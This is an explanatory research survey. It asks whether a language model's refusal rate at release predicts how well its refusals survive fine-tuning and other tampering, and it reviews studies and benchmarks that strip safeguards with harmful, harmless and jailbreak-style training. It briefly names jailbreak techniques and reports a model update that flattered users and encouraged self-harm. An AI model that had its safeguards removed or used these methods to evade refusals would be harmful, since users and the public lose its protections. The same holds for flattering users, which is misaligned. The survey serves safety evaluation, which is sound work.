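# Baseline Refusal Strength and Resistance to Tampering as Separate Properties of Language Models

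## What refusal strength and tamper resistance mean

Developers of large language models usually train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. *Baseline refusal strength* is how reliably an unmodified model declines such requests. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, and people who have the file can change them. *Tampering* means changing these numbers, or the intermediate signals the model computes while it runs, in a way that can weaken the model's protections, whether on purpose or by accident. *Tamper resistance* is how much tampering those protections survive while the model stays useful. Both properties are called safety, but a model that refuses more reliably at release may not keep refusing through more tampering.

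Two models that refuse harmful requests equally well can differ in how well their refusals survive further training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two small chat models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, a short extra course of safety training on 256 examples. Afterward, neither model gave any harmful answers on a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then trained both models further on ordinary, harmless instructions, using a light method that changes a model only in a restricted way. After 100 examples, the Llama model answered 24.5% of the harmful requests and the Qwen model 0.1%. The Qwen model needed 5,000 examples to reach 21.2%.

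The figures are averages over only two training runs, and the contrast appeared only with this light method. When the researchers let every weight change, 100 examples were enough to break both models' refusals. Still, the two scores of zero gave no indication of which model was more fragile.

### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A language model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Training sets the model's *weights*, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The model gains broad knowledge, including knowledge of dangerous subjects if the training text covered them. *Post-training*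 then shapes how the model uses that knowledge, including which requests it refuses. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and they also reward the answers that human raters prefer.

The general name for further training of an already trained model is *fine-tuning*. In its most common form, the trainer supplies pairs of an input $x$ and a wanted answer $y$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to lower

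$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the input $x$. In words, fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely. What the answers are about makes no difference to the procedure. A developer can use refusals as the answers and so teach refusal, a hospital can use medical notes, and someone with bad intentions can use harmful instructions. The formula also contains no term that protects what the model learned before. Refusals survive a later round of fine-tuning only if the new changes happen to leave them alone.

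Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the light method in the experiment above, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The weights of one layer form a table of numbers $W$, and LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. If $B$ is ten columns wide and $A$ ten rows high, LoRA adjusts 20,000, and the correction can change the layer's output in at most ten independent directions (its *rank*, hence the name). People use LoRA mainly because it takes less compute and memory. Guo and colleagues are also interested in it as a way to reduce the loss of refusals, since it limits how far the weights can drift.

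Who can tamper with a model depends on how its developer releases it. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone on the internet can download, use and modify without restriction. This is roughly the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed at a meeting in May 2026. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, so users can tamper with some closed models too, but tampering is hardest to stop when the weights are open.

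Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A company can surround a closed model with filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, but the user of an open model can switch such filters off. A company also cannot take back an open model after releasing it. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

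After release, an open-weight developer can rely only on what is in the weights. Here, a *safeguard* is anything trained into a model to prevent harmful output. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include filters and monitoring.

Developers rarely publish evidence on how well safeguards withstand modification. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model family, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests conducted before release. This lack of evidence would matter much less if refusal scores predicted tamper resistance.

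### Refusing, resisting prompts and surviving modification

Baseline refusal strength requires only that a model decline plain harmful requests, meaning those the user types in without any disguise. An *input-space attack*, commonly called a jailbreak, tries to get harmful output through the prompt alone, without changing the model. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include writing the request in Morse code, putting it in a language that was rare in the training data, and splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A model that refuses every plain request can still produce harmful output in response to one of these attacks.

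Tamper resistance is different because tampering changes the weights that produce refusals. In an input-space attack, the weights stay fixed, so the attacker has to get past the refusal training on every attempt. After tampering, the model may comply with a plain request it would have refused before.

The two threats also call for different tests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers can never search all possible prompts. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find through prompts is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. For a model with public weights, prompt tests also leave out much of what attackers can try.

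Resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering can still be related. Che and colleagues report that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of input-space attacks. They observed this correlation in particular models and attacks, and it doesn't follow from the definitions. Showing that a model resists jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that its safeguards are hard to remove.

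### Suppressing a behaviour and removing the knowledge

One model may fail to supply a dangerous laboratory protocol because it has learned to decline, and another because it doesn't know the protocol. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for stress-testing safeguards, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of safeguard refusal-based and the second ignorance-based.

Refusal training suppresses a behaviour. Guo and colleagues explain that pre-training leaves harmful and harmless knowledge in the same weights, and that safety training keeps this knowledge in place but teaches the model to route harmful requests to a refusal instead of an answer. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), an earlier study that used synthetic data and Llama models, compatibly found that safety fine-tuning changes a model only minimally. Such a small change may be easy to undo, but it could also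 sit in a part of the model that later training rarely disturbs, so its size alone doesn't determine how well it resists tampering.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model seems to offer stronger protection than training it to refuse. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before pre-training, or they can try *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that after unlearning, even someone who jailbreaks the model gets little, because the model lacks the knowledge they want.

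Casper and colleagues note in their survey of the field that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Filtering seems to work for whole areas of science but much less well for tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. Even a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when a user pasted a relevant textbook or paper into the prompt. A user with the weights can also try to teach the model the missing material.

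Methods called "unlearning" may not actually remove knowledge from a model. If a little further training brings the knowledge back, which researchers call *relearning*, the method had mostly suppressed it. A model that has lost the knowledge should have to learn it again more or less from the beginning. The two cases are hard to tell apart from a model's answers, because a model with suppressed knowledge and a model with none can give the same wrong answers.

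The distinction also affects what counts as a strong baseline. A model with an ignorance-based safeguard may not refuse any more often, and may instead try to help and get everything wrong. Its baseline should be measured with a test of knowledge, because a refusal score would not capture the safeguard's effect.

### Kinds of tampering, and how to count it

Most research on tampering concerns three kinds:

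- *Harmful fine-tuning* trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, in order to strip out its refusals or restore dangerous abilities.
- *Harmless fine-tuning* adapts the model to an ordinary purpose, such as coding or answering questions in some field, and erodes its safeguards by accident.
- *Changes to internal activations* leave the weights alone and alter the signals passing between the layers while the model handles a request.

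Casper and colleagues list further ways of modifying a model that can damage its safety, among them deleting some of the weights, storing them at lower precision and merging two models into one. Researchers have studied these much less than fine-tuning. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "tampering" for something else, secret interference with a system during its development.)

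Anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, as Casper and colleagues state. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and measuring it requires a unit. The *tampering budget* is the amount of tampering, measured in training steps, examples or computation. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. These units have no fixed conversion, since a hundred examples can take few steps or many, depending on the size of the batches and how often the trainer goes through the set. They are also poor guides to time and money. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard can be far more resistant than others and still not be much of an obstacle to a determined person.

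The definition also requires that the model stay useful, because heavy tampering can leave a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises and the model keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they allow the ability score to fall by at most a tenth of its original value.

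Both properties can be read from a graph of the share of harmful requests a model answers against the tampering budget. Baseline refusal strength is the height at which the curve starts, with a lower start meaning stronger refusal. Tamper resistance is how much tampering it takes before the curve rises. In the experiment with Llama and Qwen, both curves start at zero but already differ at 100 examples.

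### Reading the scores

The height of that curve is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful test requests and a model with weights $\theta$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge rates the model's answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the judge, usually another language model, finds the answer unsafe, and 0 otherwise. An ASR of 24.5% means that about a quarter of the requests got a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. The name can mislead because the same percentage can refer to quite different tests. Guo and colleagues compute the ASR on plain requests, before and after fine-tuning, while papers on jailbreaks compute it on disguised ones.

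A yes-or-no verdict also treats a vague, useless answer like a detailed one if the judge calls both unsafe. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a finer grade after finding that many celebrated jailbreaks produced vacuous or incoherent text. Their *StrongREJECT score* for one answer is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

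"Refused" is 1 if the tested model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. A language model grades how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and each grade is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer with 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for convincingness gets rescaled grades of 0.75 and 0.5, which average to 0.625. A lower score is again safer. The score deliberately combines willingness with ability, and an average of 0.5 can mean that the tested model answered half the requests perfectly or gave mediocre answers to all of them.

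The usual measure for ignorance-based safeguards is *WMDP-Bio*, the biology part of a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues built with experts in biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the dangerous kind, so publishing them reveals little that an attacker could use. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Che and colleagues measured 70% for a Llama 3 model before any unlearning. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, though a low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge has been removed or is only hidden. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

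*Utility* is a model's general ability. Researchers mostly measure it as accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Higher accuracy is better, and a safety score means little without a utility score for the same model.

### What the answer could be

Baseline refusal strength might predict tamper resistance. More thorough safety training could make a model refuse more reliably and also make its refusals harder to remove. If so, a ranking of models by ASR at release would stay largely the same after each model received the same amount of tampering. This would help developers, because they could estimate tamper resistance from quick refusal tests instead of having to attack the model.

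The two properties might also be unrelated. A refusal test measures only outputs, and very different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. The test also can't distinguish between models that all score close to zero. The Llama and Qwen results are consistent with the properties being unrelated but don't establish it, because the two models tied at the bottom of the scale, and differences between higher scores might still predict tamper resistance.

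The remaining possibility is that baseline strength predicts resistance only under some conditions. It might do so among models that share the same pre-training but not across families, for accidental erosion but not for deliberate attack, or for ignorance-based safeguards but not for refusals. This is the easiest answer to fall back on, because almost any results will fit some set of conditions after the fact. It is useful to a developer only if it specifies the conditions in advance and then holds for models that were not used to find them.

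## Fine-tuning experiments on models that start equally safe

The most direct way to test whether a refusal score predicts tamper resistance is to give models with the same score the same fine-tuning and compare the results. If the score fully determined tamper resistance, the models would end up equally safe or equally unsafe. The early experiments on fine-tuning and safety had a simpler aim, but they include one such comparison.

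### Ten examples in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited, and used GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers graded 5, so it is a strict version of the ASR. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 1.8% for GPT-3.5. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the rates were 50.0% and 88.8%. The fine-tuning took five training steps for Llama and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5.

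Ordinary harmless data did less damage, but it did some. One pass through a common set of everyday instructions raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5's from 5.5% to 31.8%. (GPT-3.5 starts higher here because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions for each dataset.)

In both experiments the model with the lower rate at the start also had the lower rate at the end, which fits the idea that baseline strength predicts resistance. With only two models, that could easily be luck. A third experiment in the same paper is more useful because both models began at 0%. Its ten training examples contained nothing openly harmful. After three passes through them, GPT-3.5 had reached 7.3% and Llama 54.2%. After ten passes, GPT-3.5 was at 87.3% and Llama at 68.2%. So GPT-3.5 looks far more resistant than Llama after three passes but less resistant after ten. The comparison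 is rough, since OpenAI's service controlled the training of GPT-3.5 and a pass may not have meant the same thing for both models. Still, it is an early sign that models with equal starting scores can respond very differently as fine-tuning continues.

These numbers are out of date for OpenAI's models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) fine-tuned the later GPT-4o-mini on harmless data and found that it complied with fewer harmful requests afterward, probably because OpenAI had added safety measures to its fine-tuning service. Open-weight models can be fine-tuned without such a service. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B on ten harmful examples with LoRA, after which the ASR was between 67.5% and 75% on three sets of harmful requests.

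### Three versions of the same model

The contrast between Llama and Qwen described earlier is part of a larger experiment. Guo and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the one its developer released, one trained further on 256 safety examples, and one trained further on about 10,000. The larger set paired harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. On the test requests published by Qi and colleagues, the released Llama had an ASR of 6.2% and the released Qwen 7.3%. All four versions with extra safety training scored 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same kind of harmless instructions. The table gives the ASR, averaged over two training runs.

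| Version | Start | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
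| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Under full fine-tuning, the two Llama versions that started with an attack success rate (ASR) of zero finished 26 percentage points apart. The released Llama, which had the highest starting ASR, finished between them. Under LoRA with 100 examples, the released model finished safest of the three, and its ASR fell from 6.2% to 2.4%.

The order changes with Qwen. Under full fine-tuning, the released Qwen did best and the 256-example version did worst. Under LoRA with 100 examples, all three stayed below 5% and the 256-example version did best, but with 5,000 examples it was the worst again. Guo and colleagues also repeated the full fine-tuning with a second harmless dataset. The released, 256-example and 10,000-example versions of Llama ended at 66.9%, 71.0% and 64.5%, and those of Qwen at 73.6%, 79.6% and 67.8%.

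Despite these changes, the 256-example version finished worst in all four comparisons that used full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Its short refusal training had brought its score down to zero, but after tampering it did worse than even the released model it came from.

Even this ranking depends on which harmless examples the tampering uses. To test whether the damage came from a few examples whose training signal conflicts with safety, Guo and colleagues also selected sets of 100 with as little conflict as possible. Neither set prevented the collapse, but both changed the ranking. With one selection method, the three Llama versions ended almost level, at 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.6%. With another, the ranking reversed, and they ended at 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%, with the 256-example version first and the 10,000-example version last.

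The models also lost general ability. Guo and colleagues call this loss mild, which is accurate for Qwen but understates the loss for Llama. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% for the released version, from 66.5% to 52.5% for the 256-example version and from 63.1% to 47.2% for the 10,000-example version. Each lost about a fifth to a quarter of its accuracy. Under the limit that Hossain and colleagues use, a loss of at most a tenth, none of these would count as successful tampering. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced all three Llama versions to between 27% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

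LoRA did much less harm to ability. None of the six versions lost more than about 5% of its MMLU accuracy, even with 5,000 examples. This makes the last column of the table better evidence than the more dramatic third column. Two Llama versions that started at 0% stayed useful after the same fine-tuning but finished at 58.8% and 31.2%.

The damage was easy to repair. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in both model families, and after 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues also recovered some refusals without training, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the ASR of the 256-example Llama from 85.7% to 34.9%, and that of the 10,000-example Llama from 59.6% to 2.1%. They conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests and have lost only the link from recognition to refusal, which fits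 their analysis of the weights and activations. The repair also adds to the problem with refusal scores, because a model that was broken and then repaired with ten examples has the same 0% ASR as an untampered model with 10,000 examples of safety training.

### What a matched start can establish

Suppose the starting score determined how a model responds to a given amount of tampering. The ASR after a budget $b$ would then be some function of the ASR at the start:

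$$\mathrm{ASR}_b = f(\mathrm{ASR}_0,\, b).$$

If $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ alone determined resistance to tampering, two models with the same $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ would also have the same attack success rate after the same fine-tuning. One solid counterexample is enough to refute this, and the Llama versions provide one if the gap between them after fine-tuning is larger than chance would explain. This comparison can't test the weaker claim that models with a lower $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ tend to be more resistant, because both versions start with the same score.

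The strong claim could still hold if the two versions were not equally safe at the start. A score of zero on 330 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of requests). More importantly, the two versions scored zero on only one test. On the StrongREJECT requests, the 10,000-example Llama refused 90.5%. The released Llama refused only 44.8% of these, compared with almost 94% on the first test. Guo and colleagues give no StrongREJECT figure for the 256-example version. If it refused less than 90.5%, the more resistant version was also safer from the start, and the first test was too easy to show the difference.

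If the models really did start equally safe, something in their training other than the starting score affects how well their safety survives fine-tuning, but the experiment can't identify it. The 10,000-example version had about 40 times as many safety examples and training steps as the 256-example version, and its requests may have differed in kind. It also began with lower general ability, scoring 63.1% on MMLU against 66.5%. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and so could the method of safety training. Guo and colleagues made another Llama version with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating a given answer. It also started at 0% and rose to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which is between the results for the other two versions.

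### Holding the amount of safety data fixed

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, removed the largest of these confounds. They started with the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and taught it to follow instructions and to refuse. Every model in a comparison got the same number of safety examples from the same pool of about 7,700. One model got the examples most similar to the data in the later fine-tuning, one got the least similar, and one got a random selection. They measured similarity by comparing the internal signals that the two kinds of text produce in a model.

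With 5,000 safety examples each, the models started with nearly equal rates of harmful answers, at 7.0% for the most similar selection, 6.7% for the random one and 6.7% for the least similar. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised these rates to 44.7%, 41.3% and 39.7% respectively, and fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries instead raised them to 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%. Hsiung and colleagues explain this as a kind of overfitting, in which safety training on a narrow range of text weakens when later training covers the same range.

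The gaps are small, and in one experiment with openly harmful data the order reversed: the least similar selection finished worst, at 69.7% against 67.0%. Hsiung and colleagues highlight differences of up to 10.33 points. For Llama-2-7B, gaps that large appeared only when the later fine-tuning also mixed in safety examples as a defence. For Llama-2-13B, they appeared without a defence, but the least similar selection had started about six points ahead. When the models started equally safe and there was no defence, the largest gap was 7.3 points.

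A second comparison in the same tables, which Hsiung and colleagues mention only in passing, favours the idea that baseline strength predicts resistance. Llama-2-7B versions trained on more safety data were safer both before and after fine-tuning. With fine-tuning on the harmless instructions, the version trained on all 7,700 safety examples went from 3.3% to 32.3%, the version trained on a random 5,000 from 6.7% to 41.3%, and the version trained on a random 1,000 from 21.7% to 56.3%. The order was the same with the dialogue summaries, and with both harmless datasets on Llama-2-13B. Here a refusal test at release would have correctly ranked the models by their safety after fine-tuning.

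These versions had the same pre-training, pool of safety examples and training method, and differed only in how much of the pool they were trained on. Guo and colleagues' versions differed in more ways, which may be why the 256-example Llama started ahead of the released model and finished behind it. Even Hsiung and colleagues' study has exceptions to the pattern. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful examples, the version trained on the full pool went from 8.3% to 89.7%, while the version trained on 1,000 random examples from it went from 17.7% to 52.7%.

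### The same model under different fine-tuning

The experiments so far applied the same tampering to different models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, instead fine-tuned the same chat models on different datasets. A language model graded the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13 on one set of requests, so it still refused almost everything. Its average was 2.82 after fine-tuning on a specially built harmless dataset and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the three averages were 1.00, 2.08 and 4.59.

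Wang and colleagues argue that the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on more than how harmful the training text is. Aligned models also refuse some harmless requests, and training that overrides those refusals can push a model in the same direction as harmful fine-tuning. Their cleanest test used four sets of 100 harmless examples with identical answers. The sets differed in how strongly the training went against the model's initial tendency to refuse. Llama's average grade on harmful requests was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 after training on the four sets, in order from weakest to strongest. The effect doesn't always carry over to harmful requests, because a model can sometimes learn a narrow exception and keep its other refusals. Most of these results come from single training runs, but a change from 1.13 to 2.82 is unlikely to be due to chance.

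This suggests how a stronger baseline could make a model easier to break. Extra safety training often makes a model refuse more harmless requests as well, and ordinary fine-tuning data would then contradict more of its refusals. That might be why the 256-example versions did worse than the released models in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but this is a guess until someone measures how many harmless requests each version refuses.

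Other experiments also found large differences between kinds of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers to a set of harmless questions, instead of the answers that came with the dataset. Safety suffered far less, so most of the damage came from the unfamiliar answers and little from training itself. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same ten harmful examples with two methods. The ASR on one test was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard, their own method, which penalises changes to the internal signals involved in refusal. The RefusalGuard model lost some ability, scoring 67% on school mathematics problems where the LoRA model scored 76%. RefusalGuard guards only against accidents, because an attacker would not use it.

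Tamper resistance is therefore specific to the kind of tampering, and a figure such as "100 examples" means little without the kind of data and the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, 100 harmless examples left the released Llama at 2.4%, while ten harmful ones took the same model to about 70%, though the two results come from different tests.

### How much of this is chance

Two training runs with the same model, data and settings give different results, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. To measure this variation, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless datasets, with five runs for each combination, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models less safe, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests after one run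 and 82% after another.

This gives a rough yardstick for the other experiments. For five runs, a range of nine points corresponds to a standard deviation $s$ of about 3.9 points. If each of two models gets $n$ runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2/n},$$

which is 3.9 points for two runs each and 5.5 points for one. The yardstick comes from other models and another test. It also comes from the noisiest case Fraser and colleagues found, so it probably overstates the typical noise.

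By this measure, the 26-point gap between the two matched Llama versions under full fine-tuning is nearly seven standard deviations, and the 28-point gap under LoRA with 5,000 examples is slightly more. Chance variation between fine-tuning runs can't plausibly explain either gap. Guo and colleagues' paper also contains a second set of results for 100 randomly chosen examples, with 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4% where the main results have 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6%. The figures differ by up to four points, but their order is the same. The smaller gaps would not be surprising if the versions were equally resistant. The 256-example and 10,000-example versions of Qwen finished 4.9 points apart, and the two Llama versions finished 6.5 points apart on the second dataset.

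Hsiung and colleagues report only one result per condition, so any single gap for Llama-2-7B could be noise. The direction of the gaps is more convincing than their size, because the least similar selection scored lower than the most similar one in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two amounts of safety data. The effect of similarity is probably real but small.

Testing also adds noise, because the same model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a model by one answer per request misclassifies 7.6% of requests. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models vary more in this way than the original models, so scores after tampering are less precise than scores before it.

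Safety training also introduces chance variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and compared how often jailbreak prompts worked on each. About 19% of the variation between models came from the order of the examples in post-training, and 32% came from differences between pre-training runs on the same data. They did not study tampering, but there is no obvious reason tamper resistance should vary less. Two versions of Llama trained on 256 safety examples might differ from each other as well as from the version trained on 10,000. To attribute the 26-point gap to the amount of safety data, researchers would have to repeat both the safety training and the subsequent fine-tuning several times for each amount, and two runs are too few for that.

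## Comparisons across released open-weight models

Guo and colleagues compared versions of two models under a few kinds of fine-tuning. Developers want to know more broadly whether the models that refuse best at release also best resist whatever an attacker tries. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to allow such comparisons, and in 2026 they published results for 21 open-weight models.

### How TamperBench compares models

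The 21 models come from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Mistral families, and have up to 8 billion weights each. Sixteen are ordinary releases, and the other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which researchers had added defences. A separate extension covers models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

Every model goes through nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless examples, with and without LoRA. Three train it directly on harmful examples, one by changing every weight, one with LoRA, and one with examples in French. Three more, called jailbreak-tuning, combine harmful examples with the sort of framing found in jailbreak prompts. The last changes the model's internal activations. Each kind of fine-tuning uses 1,350 examples.

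Fine-tuning may leave a model's refusals intact if the settings are too gentle or wreck the model if they are too harsh, and the right balance differs between models. If every model gets the same settings, one can look resistant merely because the settings suit it badly. TamperBench therefore runs an automated search over 40 sets of settings for each combination of model and kind of fine-tuning, or 6,720 runs across 21 models and eight kinds of fine-tuning. Changing the activations takes seven to eight times as much compute per run, so the researchers used a single configuration for it.

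After each run, TamperBench measures the model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. It discards every run in which accuracy fell by more than a tenth of its original value, and keeps the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. For a model $m$ and a kind of tampering $a$, the result is

$$S(m,a) = \max_{c\,:\;U_c \,\geq\, 0.9\,U_0} \text{StrongREJECT}(m,a,c),$$

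where $c$ is a set of settings, $U_0$ is the accuracy before tampering and $U_c$ the accuracy afterward. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at about 44%, so a run counts only if the tampered model still scores at least 39.6%.

Two numbers then summarise each model:

$$SR_{\max}(m) = \max_{a} S(m,a), \qquad SR_{\text{mal-avg}}(m) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a \in M} S(m,a).$$

The *worst-case score*, $SR_{\max}$, is the highest result from any kind of tampering. The *average malicious score*, $SR_{\text{mal-avg}}$, is the mean over the set $M$ of malicious kinds, which excludes harmless fine-tuning. Suppose one model reaches 0.88 under every malicious kind of tampering, and another reaches 0.88 under one and 0.20 under the others. Their worst-case scores are equal, but an attacker would have to search harder to break the second model, and its lower average reflects that.

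How harmful a model can become through tampering can be stated only for a given limit on lost accuracy. An earlier version of the study selected runs for harmfulness alone, and one of them lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU-Pro accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Doubling the permitted loss to 20% raises the harmfulness scores further, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

The measurements are also somewhat noisy. For a model with 44% accuracy, a test of 560 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the permitted loss is only 4.4 points. Some runs will pass or fail by luck, although using the same questions before and after tampering reduces the problem. Taking the highest of up to 40 noisy scores also raises the results a little. These errors are too small to explain large increases in scores, but they make gaps of a few hundredths between models hard to interpret.

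### Different starting points, similar endings

Tampering succeeded against every model. All 21 worst-case scores exceed 0.74, including those of the five defended models. The six undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. A model can score that high only by answering nearly all the harmful requests in detail. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging kind of tampering.

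Two of these six models provide the most direct comparison for testing whether baseline strength predicts resistance. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before any tampering, so it was already giving substantial help with harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct appears to have started with stronger refusals. When Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each untampered model, Llama had refused three requests and Mistral none. Ten answers are very few, but Guo and colleagues found that the later Llama 3.1 refused 44.8% of the StrongREJECT requests, which also suggests that Llama 3 refuses a fair share of them. After tampering, Mistral's worst-case score was 0.90 and Llama's was 0.88.

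Llama's stronger initial refusals left it almost no safer than Mistral after tampering. Comparing the two models by how much their scores rose would be misleading, because a model with weak refusals starts with a higher score and looks resistant when its score has little room to rise. Mistral's score rose by only 0.26, but the largest possible rise was 0.36.

The untampered scores may also understate how reliably these models refuse in normal use. Two of Llama's ten sampled answers continued the user's text before replying to it, which chat models seldom do when a request arrives in the format their developer trained them on. The test format may therefore have weakened the refusals before any tampering.

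### Base models and post-trained models

The 16 ordinary releases form eight pairs, each made up of a *base* model, which has had only pre-training, and a version that has also had post-training. If post-training made a model harder to tamper with, the post-trained model in each pair should end with the lower score.

The post-trained Qwen3 models ended with lower malicious scores than their base versions, but the post-trained Llama 3 models ended with higher ones. The earlier version of the study, which used less tampering, reports the average malicious score for seven of the pairs. A small grading model trained to imitate the main judge produced the scores below.

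| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The direction of the difference is the same at every size within a family, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the StrongREJECT score also depends on the quality of the answers, which accounts for most of the difference at 8 billion parameters. The pattern is therefore not enough to conclude that Alibaba's post-training builds in some tamper resistance and Meta's removes it.

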